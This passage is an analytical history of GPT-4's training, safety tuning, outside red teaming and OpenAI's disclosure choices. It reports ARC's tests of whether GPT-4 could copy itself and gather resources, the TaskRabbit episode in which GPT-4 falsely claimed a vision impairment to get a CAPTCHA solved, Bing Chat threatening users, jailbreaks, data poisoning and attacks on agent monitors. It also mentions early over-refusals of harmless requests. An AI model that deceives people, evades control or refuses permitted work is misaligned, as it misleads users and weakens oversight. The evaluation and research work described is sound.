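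OpenAI later applied the scaling law to GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's compute. In the company's numbering, a full step in the GPT series stands for a hundredfold increase in compute, and a half step for a tenfold increase. In the 2025 discussion about the model, a researcher said that OpenAI's ability to predict the loss on test data was still a defining feature of the series. Mark Chen told Kantrowitz that GPT-4.5 was proof "that we can continue the scaling paradigm". But OpenAI didn't release a graph with GPT-4.5 like the ones for GPT-4, so outsiders can't check how good the forecast was.

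The abilities were harder to predict. Deciphr AI quotes a speaker saying that GPT-4.5 had "incredibly nuanced abilities" that nobody had expected. The team also hadn't expected some parts of its work to behave so differently at larger scale.

One speaker suggested that the law keeps holding because a few useful concepts appear constantly in human writing, while a great many appear rarely. On this account, a model learns the common ones first. More compute and text let it learn rarer ones, but each rarer concept helps with fewer predictions, so the loss keeps falling by smaller and smaller amounts.

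The scaling law itself implies diminishing returns. In the invented example, going from a hundredth of GPT-4's compute to all of it lowers the loss by 0.12, and a further tenfold increase lowers it by only 0.04. Many users were disappointed with GPT-4.5, and in *GPT-4.5* Lockwood calls it "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". This seems wrong as a statement about the loss, since smaller gains are consistent with the law. Lockwood has a stronger case if the complaint is that the improvement didn't justify the model's high price.

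The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, compared GPT-4.5 with a trend based on Meta's Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months of each other. GPT-4.5's test scores were on or above the trend. tmychow argued that people were disappointed because OpenAI had released so many improved models since GPT-4, some of them smaller, that the effect of extra pre-training was hard to notice. The comparison is rough because it relies on outside estimates of compute and doesn't separate pre-training from post-training, which had improved since GPT-4. OpenAI (2025) wrote in GPT-4.5's system card that it had used "new supervision techniques" alongside the older methods.

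Post-training has since become more important in predicting a model's performance. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) attributes the drop to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on post-training a smaller model. A formula based on pre-training compute fits GPT-4.5 fairly well, but it would have ranked GPT-5 lower because GPT-5 used less compute, even though it was the better model. Models with similar compute can perform very differently after tuning, so *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best performance that developers are likely to get from a given amount of pre-training.

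## Tuning and testing the model before release

In August 2022 OpenAI had a base model that could pass exams but was awkward to talk to. Outside experts began looking for its dangers that month, mostly using tuned versions because they found the base model hard to work with. The GPT-4 system card compares two of these versions. OpenAI had tuned GPT-4-early to follow instructions, with few safety measures. GPT-4-launch, the version it released in March 2023, had further tuning to make it more helpful and less harmful. Most of the safety work during those seven months consisted of finding harmful behavior in the early version and changing the training to reduce it in later versions.

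### Turning preferences into training

OpenAI wrote that it tuned GPT-4 with methods its staff had described in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Long Ouyang and colleagues, 2022). First, contractors write good answers to sample prompts. The model then learns to imitate these answers the same way it learned to predict web pages. After this step, called supervised fine-tuning, it usually answers a question instead of following it with another question.

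Writing answers is slow, and it is easier to recognize a good answer than to compose one. Contractors therefore also rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt from best to worst. OpenAI uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. In the 2022 paper the scores have a definite meaning:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If they are equal, the prediction is 50 percent. If A scores one point more, it is 73 percent, and with three points more it is 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the contractors' actual choices as well as possible.

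The last step is reinforcement learning. The tuned model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers slightly more likely. Contractors don't have to judge each new answer, so this step can run over far more text than they could read.

The reward model is only an approximation of the contractors, though, and with enough training the other model will start producing answers that score well for bad reasons. The 2022 paper limits this by subtracting a penalty:

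reward = r − β log(p_new / p_old)

Here r is the reward model's score, p_new is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, p_old is the probability before reinforcement learning began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely loses 2.3β points, so the model's probabilities move far from their starting values only if the gain in score is large.

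The result depends heavily on what OpenAI tells the contractors to prefer. The company found that where its instructions were vague, the tuned model gave advice on committing crimes and also refused harmless requests. When asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version replied that it couldn't help people obtain harmful products. Some versions hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote.

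### GPT-4 as a grader

OpenAI relied on what it called rule-based reward models instead of writing longer instructions and collecting new rankings each time it found a problem. Each one is GPT-4 given an answer, usually the prompt as well, and a multiple-choice rubric written by people. It picks the option that fits the answer. In a simple rubric, the options are a refusal in the right style, a refusal in the wrong style (evasive or rambling, for example), an answer with disallowed content, and a safe answer that isn't a refusal.

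The grade becomes an extra reward during reinforcement learning. The model earns it by refusing prompts that OpenAI knows are harmful and answering prompts that OpenAI knows are safe. OpenAI can then change a policy by rewording a rubric, which takes much less time than a new round of rankings.

The extra reward has to be large enough to outweigh the ordinary reward model's preferences. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this model gives 2.0 points to a detailed answer to a harmful request and 0.5 to a polite refusal, because contractors usually liked detail. The rubric adds w points to the refusal and takes w away from the harmful answer. The refusal scores higher only if 0.5 + w is greater than 2.0 − w, so w has to be above 0.75. OpenAI described the same problem. It calculated the best weights for overcoming the reward model's unwanted preferences and rewrote some of the ranking data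 that conflicted with the rubrics.

Reinforcement learning also can't reward an answer the model never gives. OpenAI therefore added artificial examples of well-phrased refusals to the supervised fine-tuning, so that the model would produce some that the graders could reward.

Most of the harmful and harmless prompts were real requests from users who had consented, sorted by topic by software and human reviewers. OpenAI added prompts generated by GPT-4, prompts from existing datasets, and prompts that the outside testers had written while trying to make the model misbehave. Using the testers' prompts was the most direct way the testing changed the product. A tester who got GPT-4-early to give instructions for making a dangerous chemical had also supplied an example for training the next version to refuse. OpenAI published one such prompt with both versions' answers, and the released version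 declines.

A model that has seen only harmful prompts about chemicals might learn to refuse every question about chemistry. To prevent this, OpenAI had its models rewrite disallowed requests to be harmless but otherwise as similar as possible, and used the rubrics to check that GPT-4 answered the new versions. It also paid contractors to try to get around the refusals and rank the model's responses.

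GPT-4 helped correct its own factual errors in a similar way. To reduce summary details that weren't in the original text, OpenAI had GPT-4 write a response, list everything in it that was made up, rewrite it without those parts, and check the new version, repeating this up to five times. If the final check found nothing made up, the original and corrected responses became another pair of ranked answers for the reward model. For false statements about the world in general, OpenAI used answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as wrong. ChatGPT came out at the end of November, so one benefit of waiting to release GPT-4 was several months of public complaints about a weaker model's answers.

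### What the tuning changed

| What OpenAI measured | Result for the tuned GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Responding to requests for disallowed content | 82% less than GPT-3.5 |
| Handling sensitive requests, such as medical questions, according to policy | 29% more often than GPT-3.5 |
| Toxic text on a standard set of prompts | 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5 |
| Avoiding false statements about the world | 19 percentage points better than GPT-3.5 |
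| Avoiding additions to a text it was given | 29 percentage points better than GPT-3.5 |
| Average on multiple-choice exam questions | 74.0%, against 73.7% for the base model |

The 82 percent figure, which people quote most, is a relative reduction, so it could describe a fall from 50 percent to 9 percent or from 1 percent to 0.18 percent. It also comes from prompts that OpenAI had collected, many of which resembled the ones it trained on. People who invent new ways around the refusals will get harmful answers more often than the figure suggests. The figure also doesn't account for how useful the responses are, and a harmful answer from GPT-4 may help someone more than the same kind of answer from GPT-3.5.

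OpenAI disclosed failures of the released model in the system card. One page, which compares the early and released versions, includes a request for an antisemitic message phrased so that Twitter wouldn't remove it. The released model complied with a message expressing strong dislike toward people who follow Judaism. The card also shows a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past the model's refusals, that still worked at launch.

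Tuning barely changed the exam scores, but it damaged the model's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 70 percent, it is right about 70 percent of the time. On a sample of questions from MMLU, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.7 percentage points for the base model and 7.4 after post-training.

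OpenAI didn't explain this, but the two kinds of training reward different things. If A is the correct answer to 70 percent of the questions of some type, a model in pre-training gets the lowest loss by giving A a probability of exactly 70 percent. Its average loss is then 0.61, compared with 0.93 if it gives A a probability of 95 percent. During reinforcement learning, a model that earns a point whenever people like its answer scores highest by choosing A every time, so it isn't rewarded for leaving a realistic 30 percent probability on the other answers. In practice, the released model's stated probabilities were a worse guide to when it might be wrong.

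### The outside testers

OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts to test the model and thanked 41 of them by name. Their fields included cybersecurity, chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, disinformation, fairness, law, education, healthcare and the long-term risks of AI. OpenAI called this testing red teaming, though it noted that the term traditionally has a narrower meaning in computer security. The experts could use GPT-4-early and several later versions with unfinished safeguards. OpenAI's own staff tested the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release.

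The early versions were useful for this testing because they refused so little. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (2023) notes that most researchers who had tried to get dangerous information out of ChatGPT had used a public version that already had safety features. Someone testing GPT-4-early could find out what the model was able to answer, as well as which requests it would refuse.

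In tests on weapons, the testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was that GPT-4 could help people find and understand hard-to-find public information, and that this would matter most to people without scientific training. But GPT-4's answers were often vague or impractical, and longer ones contained more errors. Testers couldn't get it to design new biochemical substances.

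The cybersecurity testers found that GPT-4 could explain some weaknesses in short pieces of code but was poor at exploiting them. It wrote convincing deceptive emails when given background on the target. A chemist connected it to tools for searching the literature and ordering compounds, and the combined system found purchasable alternatives to a leukemia drug. The drug was a harmless choice, but OpenAI acknowledged that the same thing could be done with dangerous compounds. This finding probably remains the most relevant, because many people now use such models with other software attached.

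OpenAI wrote that its testers tended to come from English-speaking, Western countries and to have a lot of formal education. It also wrote that it had built and tested most of its safeguards in English. The Financial Times (2023) interviewed several testers. Roya Pakzad found that GPT-4 made up more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, got prejudiced answers to questions about particular groups.

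Two other testers thought the method itself had limits. Heather Frase, who had tested whether GPT-4 could help criminals, argued that systems behave differently once people are using them, according to CSET, the Georgetown University research center where she worked. Frase wanted a public record of incidents, like those kept for consumer fraud. Aviv Ovadya told Marketplace in *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* that the testing had to go further. Futurism's *How About a Break?* reports that after the release, Ovadya got both ChatGPT and Google's Bard to write scam emails and conspiracy propaganda on the first try by saying the text was for educational purposes. Ovadya proposed giving early access to people who could prepare defenses, because some harmful uses would get through no matter what the testers found.

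### Could it acquire resources and copy itself?

The most unusual test came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studied how advanced AI might escape human control. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, led its evaluation team, which wanted to know whether GPT-4, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to shut down.

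A language model only produces text, so ARC built a simple program around GPT-4. The program gave GPT-4 a description of the situation and the available tools, ran any commands it wrote, and sent back the results. GPT-4 could also write out its reasoning and hand parts of the job to copies of itself. ARC tested it on parts of the larger problem, including setting up another language model on a new server, running a phishing attack on a particular person, making high-level plans and hiring people online for small jobs.

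ARC found the model ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, Barnes said, for example, that GPT-4 could list the steps of a phishing campaign but put them in the wrong order, with the email going out before the website it linked to was built. Its plan read more like an article warning potential victims than a plan for an attack. Barnes was more impressed by how quickly it grasped the setup of servers and programs it was running in, which she had found hard to explain to people.

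The result had limits, most of which OpenAI listed in the system card. ARC couldn't fine-tune the model for its tasks, and it never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgment about the final version, GPT-4-launch, would require ARC to test it and do its own fine-tuning, but released the model without waiting for that. When ARC's team later compared the two versions, GPT-4-launch completed three more tasks than GPT-4-early, so the first trial had understated what the released model could do. The team still thought it highly unlikely that casual users could, without fine-tuning, get either version close to copying itself.

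ARC's staff also helped the model, sometimes by having it generate several options and picking the best, or by correcting a made-up fact to see whether it could then finish the job. Barnes explained that they were trying to remove problems that fine-tuning would probably have fixed. This help supports the main conclusion, because a model that fails with assistance would very likely fail without it. But it makes any single success much harder to interpret, including the one the public mostly heard about.

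### The TaskRabbit episode

According to the system card, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. Websites use these puzzles to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker then provided the results.

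The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later published a log of the exchange in *The TaskRabbit example*, with account details removed. The log shows how much of the work people did. ARC's prompt told GPT-4 to hire someone to open an account at a CAPTCHA-solving service, and supplied a TaskRabbit login, a debit card and a false name, Mary Brown. GPT-4 had no web browser, so a researcher followed its instructions to click and type, and described each page to it in text.

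The worker opened the account in about a quarter of an hour without asking who Mary was. GPT-4 then tried to log in, met another CAPTCHA, and planned to pass it to a copy of itself, which couldn't have solved it either. A researcher replaced this plan with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 went back to the worker, who solved one puzzle and, when a second appeared, asked the question about the robot. After GPT-4's false reply, the worker solved that one too. GPT-4 left a five-star review and a 10 percent tip, but by the time it returned to the login page, the puzzle had expired. The researcher ended the attempt before GPT-4 had logged in.

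The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticized the popular version of the story because GPT-4 had all this help. *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, a blog post that cites her, further argues that the lie came up only because ARC's staff directed GPT-4 to log into the account after it had finished its task. The log doesn't really support this, since GPT-4's own reasoning was that it should check the account, and the researcher stepped in only once it was stuck.

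The critics are right that the episode is poor evidence of independence. A person operated the browser, another account holder's money paid for the job, and a researcher supplied the idea that led to the exchange. But nobody told GPT-4 to claim a disability, and nobody edited the false excuse or the reasoning it produced. The episode shows that a tuned model could deceive someone to pursue an assigned goal, which was worth knowing in 2022, but it gives very little evidence of whether the model could have carried out the whole plan. OpenAI could have prevented much of the confusion by mentioning the hint and the failed login in the system card.

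The system card's description of ARC's tests also inspired Auto-GPT, a popular program that lets GPT-4 divide a goal into smaller tasks and work through them, according to the program's author. Nobody seems to have planned this. ARC's former evaluation team acknowledges the influence in *Managing risks of our own work*, but adds that someone would probably have built such a program soon anyway. Because of this influence, the team left full transcripts and some details out of its later report.

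### Microsoft's early versions

Microsoft had GPT-4 for months before the public knew it existed. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research experimented with an early, text-only version while OpenAI was still developing it, and described the results in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), published eight days after the release. In one test, they asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn by writing code for a diagram. The drawings improved over a month as OpenAI continued to develop the model, but Bubeck later said in a talk that they got worse once OpenAI began training it for safety. One drawing test is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume from the exam scores that post-training left every ability unchanged.

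In February 2023, Microsoft launched Bing Chat on an early version of GPT-4, and the chatbot soon produced threats against users and claims to be conscious. This happened mainly in long conversations, and Microsoft first responded by limiting each one to five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. The behavior was embarrassing because experts had been testing the model for half a year. It isn't clear how much OpenAI's version of the model was to blame and how much Microsoft's changes were, but the companies had released a GPT-4 chatbot to the public before OpenAI finished its safeguards.

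Microsoft had warning, because users in India had complained about similar behavior in November 2022, when the company was testing the chatbot there under the name Sidney. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* reports tests in Indonesia as well. Microsoft didn't at first disclose the Indian test or what it had learned from it, as Semafor noted, although transparency was one of the company's principles for responsible AI.

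In 2021, OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to examine powerful models before their release. The more serious allegation is that Microsoft ran this test on Indian users without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* attributes this finding to an April 2026 investigation in The New Yorker, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents.

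The November complaints prove that the chatbot was in public use, but not which model it used. Better evidence of that came in 2024, when Microsoft first denied to The New York Times that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model, then acknowledged that some of the answers had come from an early GPT-4 and that the board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand. The central claim therefore seems true, but the part about OpenAI's advice depends on The New Yorker's sources.

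Microsoft has also written that the board's review process covered GPT-4. That can also be true if the board reviewed the model after the Indian test and before a wider launch. But the board was supposed to review models before people used them, and it had not reviewed GPT-4 before the Indian test, when ordinary people first used it.

### A tester's complaint

Nathan Labenz ran a video company, Waymark, that had been an OpenAI customer for at least a year when he got access to GPT-4 as a tester. He called it exciting, scary and confusing in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*. Labenz came to think that OpenAI wasn't taking safety seriously enough for a model this capable, and he raised the matter with its board of directors, which was separate from the joint board that Microsoft had bypassed.

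Labenz, in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, published in November 2023 just after the directors had dismissed Altman, wrote that the board didn't know about the jailbreaks and hadn't even tried GPT-4. (His answer to the question in the title was that he didn't think so.)

His criticism of the staff is weaker than his criticism of the board. An outside tester sees only the model and a few messages from the company, and can't tell how many people are working on the problems. Labenz later decided that OpenAI had been doing a great deal, and by the time of his interview with Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Nathan Labenz on the final push for AGI*, he considered its leaders among the most thoughtful in the industry. Most of the other testers of OpenAI's models who spoke to Sherwood News in 2024 found the process robust and believed that the company took safety seriously.

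The directors had the authority to delay GPT-4, and they would have learned more from an hour using the early version than from a summary by the executives they were supposed to oversee. One encounter is weak evidence of what every director knew. But OpenAI had made it too easy for directors not to try the model if even one of them still hadn't done so months after training ended.

### Forecasting the effect of a delay

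OpenAI also asked whether releasing GPT-4 would make AI more dangerous by encouraging competitors to hurry. It called this acceleration risk and gave it as one reason for spending six months on safety research and testing before the launch.

OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions to predict how the timing, publicity and commercial terms of GPT-4's launch would affect measurable signs that AI development was accelerating. They expected that delaying the launch by another six months would reduce acceleration, as would publicizing GPT-4 less than GPT-3. A separate internal study concluded that GPT-4 would affect international stability mainly by raising demand for rival products in other countries.

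OpenAI published these findings in the system card but did roughly the opposite. It released GPT-4 in March instead of September, with a live demonstration by its president and a list of businesses already using it. OpenAI partly defended the publicity by arguing that recent launches had shown that keeping quiet may achieve little when anyone can try a striking new ability themselves. It was presumably thinking of ChatGPT, which it had introduced modestly as a research preview. The system card offers no similar argument for not delaying the release.

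There were some reasons not to delay GPT-4 further. By March, Bing Chat had been running on it for five weeks, and ChatGPT had already alarmed OpenAI's competitors. Anthropic released Claude on the same day as GPT-4. Six more months might have done much less good than the forecasters expected, and OpenAI called the forecasting method experimental. It didn't publish how many forecasters took part, how large an effect they predicted or how confident they were, so readers can't tell how strong a warning it ignored. The only predictions about a delay that OpenAI reported favored waiting, and it gave no reason for going ahead.

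### What the seven months bought

The time spent on tuning and testing improved the model. GPT-4-early would explain how to plan an attack or launder money, and the released version refused the same requests. Some of this work took months and would have been hard to speed up, because experts had to find problems before OpenAI could write rubrics for them, retrain the model and have the experts try again. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times in 2025 that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

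The testing was much weaker on what would happen after the release. ARC had used a person as a substitute for a web browser, expecting that real browsing tools would follow, and those tools were available by June. Auto-GPT appeared within weeks of the release. The system card did not cover image input or custom fine-tuning, even though OpenAI wrote in it that methods like fine-tuning could lead to sudden jumps in what the same base model can do. The most public failure was in Bing Chat, which Microsoft controlled.

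None of these gaps led to a known catastrophe, mostly because GPT-4 wasn't capable enough to carry out long plans reliably, so OpenAI could get by with weak safeguards. The seven months are therefore a better example of how to improve a chatbot than of how to establish that a more powerful system is safe.

### Shorter tests, stronger models

OpenAI didn't keep to this schedule. It knew that it would have little time to test GPT-4o in May 2024. To be ready when the model was, it rehearsed the tests for weeks and hired evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A company representative said in an article carried by the Sun Journal that OpenAI planned to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming.

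In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days instead of months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that they sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and quotes a current tester who thought the company should have become more cautious. The comparison is a little unfair, since GPT-4's six months included building methods that later teams could reuse, and automated tests run quickly. But automation helps mainly with dangers that someone has already thought of, and a one-week test would have missed the abilities that took two months to find in GPT-4.

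Models have since become far more capable of the kind of independent work that worried ARC. ARC's evaluation team is now a separate organization, METR, which measures how long a human programmer would need for the tasks an AI system can complete. According to Understanding AI, METR's estimate is about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

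Outside testing has become more organized since GPT-4. In October 2024 the American and British governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, an arrangement that didn't exist when OpenAI was choosing its 50 experts. METR has run trial risk assessments with several large AI companies, and in March 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's own report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work.

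What testers examine has also changed. GPT-4's testers examined the model but not OpenAI's own precautions. In 2023 Barnes argued that a company should have to pass a safety evaluation before building a much larger model, not only before releasing one, because use inside the company could be almost as risky as use by the public. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

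## Deciding what to publish

OpenAI released a 98-page document with GPT-4, made up of the technical report and the system card. In one sentence near the start, OpenAI listed what it had left out: the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. The list ends with "or similar", which presumably covered the training run's length, cost and energy use.

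OpenAI published only a few lines about how it made GPT-4. The model is a Transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models. OpenAI trained it on public and licensed text, nearly all from September 2021 or earlier, and then tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Most of the document is about what GPT-4 could do and what harm it might cause. It contains exam and benchmark scores, the forecasting graphs (which show compute in relative units), the system card and the credits. OpenAI also released OpenAI Evals, free software for writing tests of a model and inspecting its answers one at a time.

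OpenAI was often candid about how it tested GPT-4, and it disclosed more about how it ran the exams than about how it built the model. It printed exam prompts, described its grading, and mentioned a bug that had limited the length of answers on two math contests. It also reported that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, had accidentally got into the training text, so it left out the BIG-bench results.

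### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI had told readers much more about its earlier models.

| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1.5 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters | Withheld |
| Architecture | Number and width of layers | Number and width of layers, for eight model sizes | "Transformer-style" |
| Hardware | Not given | Nvidia V100s in a Microsoft cluster, number not given | Withheld |
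| Training compute | Not given | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | Withheld |
| Dataset | 8 million web pages, chosen through Reddit links | Five sources, with the size and share of each | "Publicly available" and licensed data |
| Training settings | Batch size, but not learning rates | Batch sizes and learning rates | Withheld |
| The model itself | Free to download by November 2019 | Through the API only | Through ChatGPT and the API only |

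The GPT-3 paper had gaps too. Two collections of books supplied about 16 percent of the training mix, and OpenAI never identified them.

In February 2019, OpenAI published its method for building GPT-2 but withheld the largest version because people might use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released that version nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. A spammer could have run GPT-2 on an ordinary computer, so withholding it at least targeted the people who might misuse it. With GPT-4, OpenAI also withheld the method, which is useful mainly to other developers.

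According to MIT Technology Review (2023), the open-source group EleutherAI exists only because OpenAI was open enough about GPT-3 for a group of programmers to work out how it was made and build their own versions in their free time. This is good evidence that publishing helps imitators, but EleutherAI's largest model had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. OpenAI also benefited, as the GPT-4 credits include Leo Gao, who led the work on EleutherAI's main dataset, and Ben Wang, who helped build one of EleutherAI's models.

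### Competition first, safety later

OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding the details, "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models". It didn't say in the report which mattered more, but Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, did in two interviews published the day after the release.

Sutskever told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, that OpenAI was secretive about GPT-4 primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". He said safety would become a reason later, once models could easily do serious harm. In Vincent's interview for The Verge, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, he again ranked competition first, calling safety "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company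 a very long time and that many other companies wanted to do the same thing.

When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He then argued that open-sourcing an extremely powerful AI makes no sense. This is a good argument against releasing a model's weights, the file that contains its trained parameters, because anyone who has the file can train away the refusals and run the model without supervision. But many of the critics wanted a description of GPT-4 rather than a copy, and the danger of releasing the weights doesn't justify withholding details such as the number of parameters.

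The safety reason for withholding details is weak for most of the items that OpenAI listed. Someone who wants GPT-4's help with a scam needs an account and a way around the refusals, and gains nothing from knowing the parameter count. A rival can use that number to estimate how large a model it has to build and what it will cost to run. A rival can also use the training compute and hardware details to work out how many chips to order, but only organizations that can afford thousands of chips can act on that information, which excludes ordinary criminals but not governments.

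It is less clear whether a developer should publish how it built its dataset. If attackers know which websites a developer copies, they can plant text there to influence the next model. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) that an attacker could have taken control of 0.01 percent of the images in some public datasets by buying $60 worth of expired domain names. This risk is a reason not to publish an exact list of addresses before training, but only a weak reason to hide the proportions of books, code and web pages afterward.

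Details of the safety training could also help someone defeat it. Yet OpenAI explained this part of the training method best, and even published a working jailbreak. If preventing misuse had been the main concern, OpenAI would more likely have published the parameter count and withheld the jailbreak.

Acceleration risk is a better safety argument for secrecy than the one about criminals. If a race between laboratories is dangerous, anything that helps a rival catch up is a safety problem, so OpenAI's competitive reason for secrecy is also a safety reason. This argument is coherent and covers everything on the list. But it would also justify any secret that makes OpenAI money, so outsiders have little reason to accept it on the company's word. The publicity around the launch also probably did more to speed up OpenAI's rivals than publishing the model's layer sizes would have.

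Competition explains nearly everything on the list, including items that look harmless. An exact figure for energy use, for example, would have let a rival estimate the training compute. But commercial secrets lose their value over time. Knowing GPT-4's size would have helped other laboratories a lot in March 2023 and would help them very little now, yet OpenAI has never published it.

### Ben Schmidt on training data

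The historian and data scientist Ben Schmidt, then a vice president at Nomic AI, wrote the best-known complaint on the day of the release. In *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, Schmidt (2023) argued that training data shapes everything a model produces, so people have to know what is in it to decide where they shouldn't use the model. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had voted for, and for GPT-3 it used that collection as a standard for filtering other pages. Schmidt's team mapped a public re-creation of the GPT-2 text and easily found awful material in it. Nobody outside OpenAI could check GPT-4's training data even in this indirect way.

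One could argue that the finished model's behavior is what matters, and people can test that directly. Post-training changes the behavior a great deal, and nobody could read trillions of words of training text. Outside testers found prejudice and made-up facts in GPT-4's output without seeing its training data.

But testers find only the problems they look for, and even a short description of the data helps them decide where to look. OpenAI had reported that 93 percent of the words in GPT-3's training text were English, an obvious warning to anyone planning to use the model in another language. Publishing a similar figure for GPT-4 would have done OpenAI almost no harm. Schmidt exaggerated in calling informed decisions "impossible" without the data, but they were harder than they needed to be.

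Schmidt also suspected that OpenAI had an unstated reason for hiding its training data, which was to make lawsuits harder to bring. Artists were suing Stability AI, whose image generator had learned from a public dataset, and Vice's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* points out that people could search that dataset for their own pictures. Vincent asked Sutskever about this, and Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the parameter count. Sutskever did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material.

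Avoiding lawsuits is a plausible motive for OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4, and one a company could hardly admit to, but there is no direct evidence that it was the deciding reason. It would also explain only why OpenAI withheld details of the training data, since disclosing other details, such as the number of parameters, would not have given authors grounds to sue. Several authors sued within months anyway, and The New York Times sued in December 2023.

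### Sasha Luccioni on reproducibility

Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Vice that it was hard for scientists to rely on results they "can't verify or replicate". Luccioni also objected that OpenAI had left out the human work of rating answers and the emissions from training. In a Nature article excerpted by Library Learning Space (2023), Luccioni called closed models dead ends for science because only their owners can build on them.

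Most scientists could not realistically have replicated GPT-4. Even with complete instructions, a university would have needed thousands of chips for months. Verifying the test results was much cheaper and required only access to the model, which OpenAI was selling. Some outsiders did this at once. The programmer Horace He reported that GPT-4 solved all ten of the older Codeforces problems he tried and none of ten recent ones, which suggests that the older ones were in its training data.

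Even so, access to a product is less useful for checking results than access to a fixed model. OpenAI ran its exams on internal versions from December 2022, February 2023 and 1 March 2023, so a customer on launch day could not test exactly the same versions. Now that OpenAI has retired the model, nobody outside the company can repeat the tests at all.

Outsiders also have to trust OpenAI's check for exam questions that had leaked into the training text, because only someone with that text could run a better one. OpenAI removed spaces and symbols, took three random 50-character pieces of each question, and searched the training text for them. OpenAI acknowledged that this check would miss reworded questions.

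Willison's *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* quotes Anna Rogers, a researcher in language technology, who proposed that reviewers should not require researchers to compare their work with a model that isn't open and reasonably reproducible. This rule seems sensible for a paper about a new training method. It works less well for a paper about the dangers of AI, where the most capable models matter most whether or not they are open.

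### Thomas Wolf on press releases

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, complained in *GPT-4 is bigger and better than ChatGPT—but OpenAI won’t say why* (2023) that OpenAI was now "a fully closed company" and that its scientific communication was "akin to press releases for products". William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that OpenAI's GPT-4 report felt academic but that readers could not validate its results. The writer and psychologist Gary Marcus complained in a newsletter of "substituting press releases for science".

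Wolf is right about the half of the report that covers building the model. His criticism applies less to the half about testing, because few companies would put results like the poor math-contest score or the missed forecast in a press release. The name "technical report" made the omission look dishonest, and a title such as "GPT-4 evaluation report" would have avoided much of the complaint.

Several of these critics worked for companies that made money from open models or tools, so they had commercial interests too, but that doesn't affect their arguments. Sutskever conceded one of them, telling Vincent there was "merit" in the idea that having more people study a model would help make it safe. He said OpenAI gave certain academic and research institutions access to its systems for that reason, but OpenAI still chose who could study its mistakes. Jess Whittlestone, then head of AI policy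 at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but that no company should make such decisions alone.

### The promise to tell someone

OpenAI partly addressed that objection in the report, writing that it planned to give further technical details to "additional third parties" who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It did not name these parties or say when it would share the details.

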